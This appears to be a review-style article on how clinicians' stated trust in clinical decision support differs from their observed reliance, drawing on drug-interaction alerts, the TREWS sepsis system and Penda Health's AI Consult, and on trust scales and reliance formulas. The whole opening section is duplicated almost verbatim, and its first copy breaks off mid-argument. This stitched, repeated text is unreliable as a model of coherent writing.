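# Stated and behavioral measures of reliance on clinical decision support

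## Clinical decision support and the difference between trusting and relying

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or a risk estimate about a particular patient. It uses data already in the electronic health record, such as laboratory results, current medicines and typed notes, and shows its output when the clinician is about to make a decision. The simplest systems apply fixed rules, for example a list of drugs that patients should not take together. Others use machine learning to find patterns of risk in the records of earlier patients. Since 2024 some clinics have also used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to comment on a diagnosis or a treatment plan. With all of these systems, the clinician normally makes the final decision.

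Clinical decision support is hard to evaluate because a good warning achieves nothing if the clinician ignores it, and a mistaken one does most of its harm when the clinician follows it. Hospitals and researchers therefore study clinicians as well as the software. Stated measures are what clinicians report in questionnaires or interviews, such as how far they trust the advice, how useful they find it or whether they intend to follow it. Behavioral measures record what clinicians do, such as accepting a recommendation, opening a tool or taking a long time over a case. The two often disagree, in large part because of what a computer can and cannot record.

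### What appears on the screen and what goes into the log

A doctor might prescribe the antibiotic clarithromycin to a patient who already takes simvastatin for high cholesterol. The antibiotic slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which can then damage muscle. As the doctor enters the order, the software shows an alert that names both drugs and the danger. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by going ahead. The log typically records the time, the drug pair, the doctor's choice and any reason picked from a menu, but not what the doctor told the patient. If the doctor told the patient to stop the simvastatin until the antibiotic was finished, the alert served its purpose, but the log still shows an override.

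Nearly all American hospitals have alerts of this kind, partly because a 2009 law paid hospitals and doctors to adopt certified electronic records. A later stage of the program required them to keep checks for drug interactions and drug allergies switched on. According to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the share of non-federal acute care hospitals with certified records rose from 59 to 97 percent between 2013 and 2014. Much of the software now comes from vendors, who tailor it less closely to the local clinic than hospitals did when they wrote their own.

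Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early antibiotics save lives. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), in use at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, estimates each patient's risk by machine learning. Its alert appears as an icon in the patient list, without a box that interrupts the clinician. Clicking the icon opens a page with the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, the measurements behind them and the state of the patient's treatment. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how the page marks the most influential measurements with a star and lets the physician confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information comes in.

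The TREWS log records the time of the alert, the time of any response and the response itself. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) used the entry of a response as their main measure of adoption in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, but they note that a physician may notice the icon and start treatment without opening the page. Bedside discussions aren't recorded either. The health record does include the antibiotic order, so researchers can compare its time with that of the alert, but they must infer that the alert led to the order.

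The language-model case comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. Its tool, AI Consult, has had two quite different designs. In the February 2024 version, the clinician pressed a button, chose a type of advice and received a reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o in a text box, with possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. The system stored the notes sent to the model and its reply, and reviewers could compare both with the final notes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, report that clinicians used the button in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations over three months. The other consultations produced no advice to study, and they were not a random sample. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician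 experiences and adoption patterns*, which mapped how Penda's staff worked, found that clinicians might skip the tool when a case looked familiar. The consultations without advice could therefore easily include cases in which a clinician felt sure but was mistaken.

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Each time the clinician moves on from certain fields of the record, the model reviews the notes and returns a color. Green appears as a check mark, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda's managers summarized the log of more than 8,000 model calls a day in one number, the "left in red" rate. This was the share of visits in which the model's last rating in any category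 was still red. The managers knew that a high rate could mean that clinicians were not seeing the alerts, were dismissing them unread, or were reading them and deciding against them.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Much later work has adopted this definition. Reliance is the act of using a system's advice in a decision.

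Lee and See link trust to reliance through a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system produce an attitude toward it, the attitude produces an intention, and the intention becomes behavior if circumstances allow. Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the state of risk that follows from doing so. Lee and See object that these definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of workload or of confidence in one's own skill, which also change what people do. The objection matters for measurement because if trusting a system meant following its advice, researchers could not ask whether clinicians who trust it follow its advice more often.

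Interviews capture clinicians' attitudes toward the advice. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German trainee in general practice said of language models, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Physicians who used TREWS similarly told Henry, Kornfield and colleagues that an alert might bring another diagnosis to mind but did not sway them. These accounts may be accurate, but checking them would require comparing what the doctors wrote and ordered after the advice appeared with what they had meant to do before.

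### Right advice, wrong advice

Whether it was good to rely on advice depends on whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, uses the standard terms. Overreliance is following wrong advice, underreliance is refusing right advice, and appropriate reliance is following right advice and refusing wrong advice. The table adds counts from the Penda safety study by Agweyu and colleagues, in which Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits that used the first version of AI Consult.

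| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance (118 visits in which it removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's notes) | Underreliance (362 visits in which the clinician kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance (67 visits in which harmful advice reached the final notes, in whole or in part) | Appropriate reliance (48 visits in which harmful advice did not) |

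Appropriate reliance requires a clinician to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100. A doctor who accepts every recommendation will make 95 correct decisions but catch none of the five errors, while a doctor who rejects every recommendation will catch all five errors but also reject the 95 correct recommendations. Neither doctor has distinguished good advice from bad, yet the first would look like an ideal user if judged by acceptance rate alone.

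An interview by Michigan Public (2026) provides an example for the top left cell. A clinician named Njeri described seeing a child while AI Consult checked her notes. "That child would have just gone home," she said. She referred the child instead, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

In the Penda counts, clinicians took up 58 percent of the harmful advice and, by the paper's calculation, 22 percent of the beneficial advice. (The 22 percent figure seems to use all 547 visits with a risk in the original notes as its denominator; the two counts in the table give 25 percent.) I would not read the difference as proof that clinicians prefer bad advice.

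## Clinical decision support and the difference between trusting and relying

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or a risk estimate about a particular patient. It uses data already in the electronic health record, such as laboratory results, current medicines and typed notes, and shows its output when the clinician is about to make a decision. The simplest systems apply fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that patients should not take together. Others use machine learning to derive patterns of risk from the records of earlier patients. Since 2024 some clinics have also used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to comment on a diagnosis or treatment plan. The clinician normally makes the final decision with all of these systems.

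Clinical decision support is hard to evaluate because its effect depends on how the clinician responds. A good warning achieves nothing if the clinician ignores it, and a mistaken one does most of its harm when the clinician follows it. Hospitals and researchers therefore study the clinician as well as the program. Stated measures are what clinicians report in questionnaires or interviews, such as how far they trust the advice, how useful they find it or whether they intend to follow it. Behavioral measures are records of what clinicians do, such as accepting a recommendation, opening a tool or taking a long time over a case. The two often disagree, partly because of limits on what a computer can record.

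### What appears on the screen and what goes into the log

Suppose a doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin to a patient who already takes simvastatin for high cholesterol. The antibiotic slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which can then damage muscle. When the doctor enters the order, the software finds the pair on its list of interactions and shows an alert that names both drugs and the danger. The doctor can cancel the order, change it or go ahead, and going ahead is an override. The log typically records the time, the drug pair, the doctor's choice and any reason picked from a menu, but not what the doctor tells the patient. If the doctor tells the patient to stop taking simvastatin until the antibiotic course ends, the alert has worked, but the log still shows an override.

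These alerts are very common in American hospitals, partly because of public money. A 2009 law rewarded hospitals and doctors for adopting certified electronic records, and a later stage of the program required them to keep drug-interaction and drug-allergy checks turned on. According to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the share of non-federal acute care hospitals with certified records rose from 59 to 97 percent between 2013 and 2014. Vendors now supply much of the software, and they tailor it less closely to local needs than hospitals did when they wrote their own.

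Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early antibiotics save lives. Five Johns Hopkins hospitals introduced the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) in stages. It uses machine learning to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. TREWS shows an icon in the patient list instead of interrupting the clinician with a box. Clicking the icon opens a page with the estimated probabilities of sepsis and death, the measurements behind them and the state of the patient's treatment. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes how the page marks the most influential measurements with a star and lets the physician confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information comes in.

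The TREWS log records the time of each alert and the time and content of any response. In *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) used the entry of a response as their main measure of adoption. They note that this measure misses physicians who notice the icon and start treatment without opening the page. The log does not record bedside discussions either. The health record includes the time of the antibiotic order, so researchers can compare it with the time of the alert, but they must infer whether the alert led to the order.

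The language-model case comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by an internship. Its tool, AI Consult, has had two quite different designs. In the February 2024 version, the clinician pressed a button, chose a type of advice and received a reply from OpenAI's model GPT-4o in a text box, with possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. The system stored the notes sent to the model and its reply, and reviewers could compare both with the final notes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, report that clinicians used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations over three months. The other consultations produced no advice to study, and they were probably not a random sample. *Mixed-methods evaluation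 of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, which mapped how Penda's staff worked, found that clinicians might skip the tool when a case looked familiar. The stored records could therefore easily miss cases in which a clinician felt sure but was mistaken.

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically each time the clinician leaves certain fields of the record. The model reviews the notes and returns a color. Green appears as a check mark, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) explains how Penda's managers summarized the resulting log of more than 8,000 model calls a day with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last rating in any category was still red. The managers knew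 that a high rate could mean clinicians were not seeing the alerts, were clicking them away unread, or were reading them and deciding against them.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability", a definition researchers still use. The agent can be a machine or another person. Reliance is the act of using a system's advice in a decision.

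Lee and See link trust to reliance through a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system produce an attitude toward it, the attitude produces an intention, and the intention becomes behavior if circumstances allow. Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the resulting state of risk. Lee and See object that these definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of workload or confidence in one's own skill, which also change what people do. The objection matters for measurement because, if trusting a system meant following its advice, researchers could not test whether clinicians who trust it follow its advice more often.

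Interviews capture clinicians' attitudes. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* quotes a German trainee in general practice as saying of language models, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Physicians who used TREWS similarly told Henry, Kornfield and colleagues that an alert might bring another diagnosis to mind but did not sway them. These accounts may be accurate, but checking them would require comparing what the doctors wrote and ordered after the advice appeared with what they had meant to do before.

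### Right advice and wrong advice

Whether reliance is good depends on whether the advice is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026) define the usual terms in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. Overreliance is following wrong advice, underreliance is refusing right advice, and appropriate reliance is following right advice and refusing wrong advice. The table adds counts from the Penda safety study by Agweyu and colleagues, in which Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits that used the first version of AI Consult.

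| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance (118 visits in which it removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's notes) | Underreliance (362 visits in which the clinician kept to a risky plan despite helpful advice) |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance (67 visits in which harmful advice reached the final notes, in whole or in part) | Appropriate reliance (48 visits in which harmful advice did not) |

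Appropriate reliance requires a clinician both to accept correct advice and to reject incorrect advice. If a system is right in 95 cases out of 100, a doctor who accepts all its advice will make 95 correct decisions but catch none of the five errors, while a doctor who rejects all of it will avoid the five errors but lose the benefit of the 95 correct recommendations. Neither doctor has distinguished good advice from bad, but a hospital that looked only at acceptance rates would mistake the first for an ideal user.

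In an interview with Michigan Public (2026), a clinician named Njeri described acting on correct advice from AI Consult, which checked her notes while she saw a child. "That child would have just gone home," she said. She referred the child instead, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

In the Penda study, clinicians followed 58 percent of the harmful advice but, by the paper's calculation, only 22 percent of the beneficial advice. (The 22 percent seems to be a share of all 547 visits with a risk in the original notes; the two counts in the table give 25 percent.) Part of the gap may come from how the study counted. When the researchers reviewed the cases of harmful advice that reviewers had graded as major, most turned out to be omissions, for example where the model endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing could count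 as having followed harmful advice, though the same thing would have happened without the tool. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer before seeing the advice, so that formulas for reliance could identify cases where the person and the machine initially differed.

Clinicians may also follow only part of the advice. In a randomized trial of the later version, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) had experts examine 1,000 outputs behind red alerts, and the experts rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 encounters, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. A hospital that counted partial adherence as acceptance would report an acceptance rate of 77 percent. The experts judged the clinician's decision justified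 in only 284 encounters, so that rate would include at least 484 encounters in which they did not find the decision justified.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. Raees and Papangelis name it among the causes of overreliance, and the two are easily confused. A radiologist who carefully checks a wrong computer reading and still agrees with it has overrelied without showing the bias. If a colleague accepts ten correct readings without examining them, each outcome counts as appropriate reliance even though the colleague showed the bias every time. The outcomes would reveal the habit only if a reading were wrong. One clinician who worked with TREWS worried about this habit in colleagues, many of whom "will quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do".

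### Why attitude and act part

Time pressure is the most obvious reason trust and reliance differ. A prescriber who distrusts drug alerts may still accept one at the end of a long shift, because switching to the alternative takes one click and overriding the alert requires typing a reason, and the log then shows only the acceptance. Conversely, Lee and See describe operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit.

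Something similar may explain when clinicians dismissed TREWS alerts. They dismissed 712 of 2,463 alerts on patients who, by later criteria, did have sepsis, and were more likely to do so in the evening and overnight, even after Henry, Adams and colleagues adjusted for how the patients presented. The researchers suggest that on busy shifts dismissing an alert may seem faster than completing the page. At Penda, some clinicians typed their notes after the patient had left to collect medicines, so even sound advice came too late to be easy to act on.

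A clinician may also reject advice from a trusted system because the patient is an exception. Sepsis guidelines call for large volumes of intravenous fluid, which can be dangerous for someone with heart failure or failing kidneys, so a physician may believe the alert but hold back the fluid. Henry, Adams and colleagues tested whether such chronic conditions were associated with more dismissals and found no significant association. Dismissal counts may miss these cases, because a physician can confirm sepsis on the TREWS page and then vary the treatment. The log then records agreement, and the departure from the guideline appears only in the orders.

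Penda had both stated and behavioral measures for the same tool. Korom and colleagues report that every clinician with AI Consult who answered a survey said it improved the care they gave, and 75 percent called the effect "substantial". In the first month of the rollout, however, these clinicians had left visits in red only slightly less often than colleagues whose alerts were hidden, although Penda's reviewers found the red alerts generally sound. Managers then coached the staff and sent each clinician their own rate and their standing among their peers, and the rate fell substantially. Clinicians may have learned to weigh the alerts, or they may only have learned how to clear them, and the survey answers are consistent with both explanations. A hospital deciding whether to keep such a tool, or a regulator deciding whether to permit it, needs a measure that can distinguish between the two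 by showing whether clinicians catch the system's errors and still use its good advice.

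## What trust questionnaires measure

Most research on trust in medical AI depends on asking people about it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review, which maps what a field has studied without pooling the results. It covers 140 studies in which people and AI systems shared a healthcare task, and only 57 of them measured trust explicitly. Among those, 41 used self-report, 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, and 17 observed behavior, such as overriding the AI or changing a decision. Only six measured calibration, by comparing people's trust or reliance with whether the AI was right. The counts overlap because some studies used several methods.

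Strong and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, conclude that this literature cannot show how far stated trust departs from observed reliance, or in which direction, because the studies measured trust in very different ways and most did not observe behavior. The self-report category alone includes trust, confidence, perceived accuracy and willingness to use a system. They define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, the kind of definition that Lee and See rejected. Twenty-eight of the 57 studies reported a rise in trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the AI, but Strong and colleagues warn against reading these increases as evidence of better-calibrated reliance.

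### How researchers ask about trust

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate twelve statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 7 for "deceptive" becomes a 1, and then average all twelve into a single trust score.

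In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) checked whether this score responds to what people know about a system. They gave 270 American adults a short story about a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing phone plans or a medical diagnosis app. The system performed well in half the stories and badly in the other half. The average score for the diagnosis app was 4.66 among people who read the favorable story and 2.66 among those who read the unfavorable one. The scale is therefore sensitive to a system's reputation, at least among lay people who have only read about it.

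Many of the twelve statements describe the machine more than the respondent's attitude toward it. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) object that such statements measure perceived trustworthiness, and that a person may think poorly of a system and still follow its advice. They also doubt that people can say much about whether a source of health advice behaves "in an underhanded manner", a phrase from one of the statements. Their own scale has ten statements about one particular piece of advice, including "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice". They wrote it for the public, so it may not work equally well for doctors and nurses.

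Ten or twelve statements take too long to repeat during a task, so researchers often use a single rating. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people rate the trustworthiness of a university course advisor, who in some conditions had an AI assistant, from 1 to 100. With a single rating, researchers can't check whether people understood the question as intended, and results from differently worded ratings are hard to compare. McGrath and colleagues cite an earlier review that counted 30 separate trust scales and many single-item measures. As a compromise, they offer three statements from the older scale: the respondent is confident in the system, the system is reliable, and the respondent can trust it. None of the three deals directly with integrity, so a clinician who thought a tool accurate but suspected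 that its maker favored certain drugs would have no obvious way to say so.

Researchers can also collect ratings after each case. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 fictional patients each. For every patient, participants accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, then rated how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. Such ratings can reveal changes that a single final score would hide. They may also be influenced by the decision just made, since someone who has accepted a recommendation has a reason to rate it well. Earlier cases seem to affect ratings too, because participants who had trusted one recommendation tended to trust the next.

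Propensity to trust is a general disposition, which researchers measure with statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". It can be a poor predictor of trust in a particular system. In the first experiment by McGrath and colleagues, propensity to trust machines correlated at 0.53 with trust in the diagnosis app when the app performed well, but at −0.09 when it performed badly. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.) A hospital that surveyed its staff's general attitude to technology before buying a tool would therefore learn little about how much they would trust the tool after a run of bad alerts.

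Finally, researchers ask what people intend to do, with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". Many trust scales mix these with statements of attitude. *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, a survey of nurses, used an eight-statement trust scale that included "I would rely on AI without hesitation". The case-by-case ratings in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues also include the likelihood of acting. If a trust score already includes intention, any correlation between that score and intended use arises partly because both measure intention.

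### What Cronbach's alpha shows

Papers that use these questionnaires usually report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, or how closely the answers to different items move together. For a questionnaire with k items, the formula is:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item score equally high on all the others, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and alpha approaches 1. Researchers commonly treat 0.70 as acceptable. Alpha was 0.94 for the Trust in Automation Scale in the first experiment by McGrath and colleagues, and 0.944 for the nurses' trust scale.

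A high alpha can come from a long questionnaire as well as from closely related items. When all items have the same variance, the formula reduces to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Five items with an average correlation of 0.75 give an alpha of 0.94, the value Kopka and colleagues found for their five trust statements. Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.3 would give 0.84, well above the usual threshold.

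Alpha can also be high when a questionnaire measures more than one thing. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate them on the Trust in Automation Scale. The answers did not fit the single dimension the scale's designers had proposed. Two dimensions, trust and distrust, fitted better. McGrath and colleagues found the same two groups of items despite the high alpha, but they note that the reversed wording of the distrust statements could have caused the split.

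The distinction has practical consequences for clinicians. An experienced nurse may be confident in a warning system and still wary of it because she knows it fails on patients with unusual vital signs. If researchers average her answers, her score will fall near the middle, close to that of a colleague who has never used the system and chose the midpoint for every question. But the two would probably respond to an alert quite differently.

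Alpha's most important limit is that it is calculated only from the questionnaire answers, so it cannot show whether those answers predict what people do. Kopka and colleagues tested this with 385 British adults. Each read about a person with symptoms and chose emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. They then saw advice from an AI, chose again and filled in the questionnaires. Among the 146 whose first choice differed from the advice, trust scores correlated with switching to the advice at only 0.35, or about 12 percent of the variance. The correlation was 0.24 for the Trust in Automation Scale and 0.07 for propensity to trust technology.

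Random error in the trust answers can explain very little of this weak correlation. In standard measurement theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so an alpha of 0.94 would cap the correlation at about 0.97. The behavioral measure was probably noisier, because each person made only one decision that could count as a switch. Several decisions per person might have given a higher correlation.

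Trust scores are much better at predicting other questionnaire answers. In the first two experiments by McGrath and colleagues, statistical models that included trust scores explained at least 70 percent of the variance in people's stated intention to use a system. But the same people answered both sets of questions in one sitting, on similar seven-point scales and about the same story. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions and call for research on actual behavior. A study by Choudhury and colleagues shows why this is necessary, since its nurses and physicians gave highly consistent trust ratings (alphas between 0.87 and 0.96) but accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

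### The patient the clinician has in mind

A trust score also depends on the situation that respondents imagine. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of them from intensive care, about their trust in AI recommendations for four kinds of patient. Forty-three (75 percent) said they would somewhat or strongly trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, and 27 (47 percent) said so for a ward patient who was deteriorating. Twenty-five (44 percent) said so for critically ill patients in intensive care, and the same number did for emergency patients without a diagnosis.

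The same people answered all four questions, so differences between groups of respondents cannot explain the drop. Strong distrust also rose, from 2 percent for stable patients to 12 percent for the critically ill. Averaging the four situations would put trust at 53 percent and hide the large difference between stable patients and the rest. A hospital that compared this average with override rates in its intensive care unit might wrongly conclude that clinicians were contradicting themselves, because the average includes their answers about more stable patients.

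How a question describes the task can even seem to reverse the pattern. The survey had suggested that clinicians trust AI most when the patient is least sick. Darla and colleagues also took five physicians and advanced practice providers through an imaginary case of septic shock. These clinicians were skeptical of AI advice on routine steps, such as the initial fluids and the choice of antibiotic in an uncomplicated case, but more open to it for complex decisions, such as continuing fluids, choosing drugs to raise blood pressure or starting steroids. Five people are too few to overturn the survey result, and both findings could be true. Clinicians may see little need for help with a step they know by heart, even if they would trust the advice, and may welcome a second opinion on a hard decision without being ready to follow it.

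The percentages may not hold elsewhere. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, flyers, meetings and word of mouth, so they could not calculate a response rate, and clinicians with strong views may have been more likely to take part. Only 22 of the 57 clinicians had used AI in clinical practice, so most answers reflect what clinicians expected of AI. Their views could change in either direction after they worked with a real system.

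### Where stated measures end

A measure can be behavioral even if the patient is fictional, as long as it records what people did and not what they say they would do. Participants in the study by Choudhury and colleagues made real choices to accept or reject, though the patients were imaginary and participants risked only points in a game. Reviews often use the word "trust" for both stated and behavioral measures, which makes it easy to present questionnaire answers as if they were behavior. Raees and Papangelis, for example, describe a common division between perceived trust, which researchers measure by asking, and demonstrated trust, which they infer from behavior.

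*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures trust by having physicians compare and rank AI responses. The study gave three AI models 315 cases from medical examinations, textbooks and similar sources. The models were OpenAI's o3 with access to tools such as literature search and image analysis, which the paper calls "agentic", o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. Three physicians, who did not know which model was which, compared the reasoning of the two o3 versions and then ranked the final answers of all three models from 1 to 3 by whose decisions they would be willing to adopt. The paper calls the first judgment "cognitive trust" and the ranking "behavioral trust".

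No physician in the study made a diagnosis, chose a treatment or changed a decision. The ranking instructions mentioned switching only as a hypothetical, asking physicians to imagine that their initial judgment had differed from the model's, so the ranking is a stated preference about adoption. Yan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.61 between the two kinds of trust and interpret it as a link between approving of a model's reasoning and relying on its answer. But the same physicians made both judgments about the same model's work on the same case. The result is consistent with the more modest conclusion that physicians who like an argument tend to like the answer it leads to.

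The label is a bigger problem for the paper's measure of overreliance. Yan and colleagues counted a case as overreliance if a physician ranked an incorrect answer first, and found 49 such cases for o3 with tools, or 24 percent of the cases it got wrong. But physicians had to rank one answer first in every case, so if all three were wrong, the study would count overreliance on one of them even if the physician would have rejected all three in a clinic.

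The paper's measure of the opposite error, "AI aversion", has the same problem. It counts every correct answer that was not ranked first, and the paper reports 37 such cases for o3 without tools, more than half of the cases that version got right. When both versions of o3 were right, at most one could be ranked first, so the other would count as a case of aversion even if the physician would gladly have used it. The rankings are good evidence that these physicians preferred the version with tools, but they cannot show how often a physician would follow a wrong answer or refuse a right one.

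Kim and colleagues do a milder version of this in their course-planning experiment. They asked participants how likely they would be to use the advisor again and called the answer a "behavioral proxy". But each participant went through the simulation only once, was told to follow the guidance, and had no later chance to return to the advisor or choose another. The reuse rating also fell when the advisor made mistakes, much like the 1-to-100 trust rating, so both may largely reflect the same impression. Their other term for the reuse rating, "anticipated reliance", is more accurate.

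Some questionnaires ask about past behavior. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use generative AI, describes a scale by Hou and colleagues on which people report how they used AI while solving a problem. The scale distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. It comes closer to measuring behavior than a general trust score does, but it still depends on what people noticed and are willing to admit. Someone who accepted an answer without thinking may not remember it, so the scale could miss the thoughtless use that a hospital would most want to detect.

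### What surveys find that logs miss

Questionnaires and interviews are still the best way to learn why clinicians hesitate to use a system. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, by Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, reviewed 27 studies, 16 of them purely qualitative. The barriers to trust included algorithms that clinicians could not inspect, too little training, and ethical concerns, such as who would be legally liable for a mistake. A doctor who fears being blamed for following a wrong recommendation may dismiss an alert that she privately thinks is right, and the log would record the dismissal without her reason for it.

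Clinicians in the Emory interviews gave more specific reasons. An emergency physician told Darla and colleagues, "There's a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs", a complaint more about the system's input data than about the system itself. Other clinicians remembered software being introduced on their wards with little or no explanation. Among the 22 survey respondents who had used AI in their work, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier, 12 named lack of trust in the recommendations and seven named disruption to their workflow.

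Surveys can also influence a design before a hospital has any logs to study. In the Emory interviews, 10 of 11 clinicians preferred an alert that let them accept or reject a change of intravenous fluid over one that had already changed the order and left them to cancel it. Eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI. Darla and colleagues treat both preferences with caution because each pair of mock alerts differed in several ways, optional alerts may be easier to miss on a busy shift, and hiding the role of AI could deprive clinicians and patients of information they would reasonably expect.

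Clinicians' reasons for often dismissing a warning also help a hospital decide what to do about it. The hospital can fix a loose sensor if nurses say that it keeps setting off the warning, or train them if they say that nobody has explained what the risk score means. The dismissal rate alone might not show which fix is needed, because it could be the same in both cases.

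## Scoring reliance when the correct answer is known

A hospital log can show that a clinician dismissed an alert, but usually not whether the alert was correct. In an experiment, researchers can choose cases whose answers they know, such as those of patients with a confirmed diagnosis, and check both the computer's advice and the clinician's decisions against those answers. Even then, some of the most common formulas for scoring reliance give the same score to a clinician who uses advice well and one who uses it badly.

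A hypothetical example shows the differences. Two clinicians, A and B, each judge whether 100 patients have sepsis. For each patient, they answer yes or no, see an AI system's answer, and then give a final answer. For both clinicians, the first answers compare with the AI's as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's first answer right | 60 | 10 |
| Clinician's first answer wrong | 20 | 10 |

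Alone, the AI is right in 80 cases and each clinician in 70. Each clinician and the AI are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree in all 70 of these cases and disagree in the other 30. Neither clinician changes an answer that the AI agrees with. Of the 20 disagreements in which the AI is right, A switches to the AI's answer in 12 and B in 6. Of the 10 in which the AI is wrong, A switches in 2 and B in 8, which leaves A with 8 right answers and B with 2. With the advice, A therefore gets 60 + 12 + 8 = 80 cases right, 10 more than alone, and B gets 60 + 6 + 2 = 68, 2 fewer than alone.

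### Agreement rate and switch rate

The two simplest scores measure how often the clinician's final answer matches the AI's and how often the clinician switches to the AI's answer after first giving a different one.

Agreement rate = final answers that match the advice / all cases

Switch rate = switches to the AI's answer / cases in which the first answer differed from the advice

Both clinicians keep their 70 matching answers and add 14 by switching, so each has an agreement rate of 84 percent and a switch rate of 14/30, or 47 percent. Neither formula includes the correct answer, so these rates cannot show that A is right in 12 more cases than B.

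The agreement rate also includes cases in which the advice changed nothing. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, use the term match rate for the share of first answers that already match the AI's. If nobody abandons a matching answer, the three rates fit together:

Agreement rate = match rate + (1 − match rate) × switch rate

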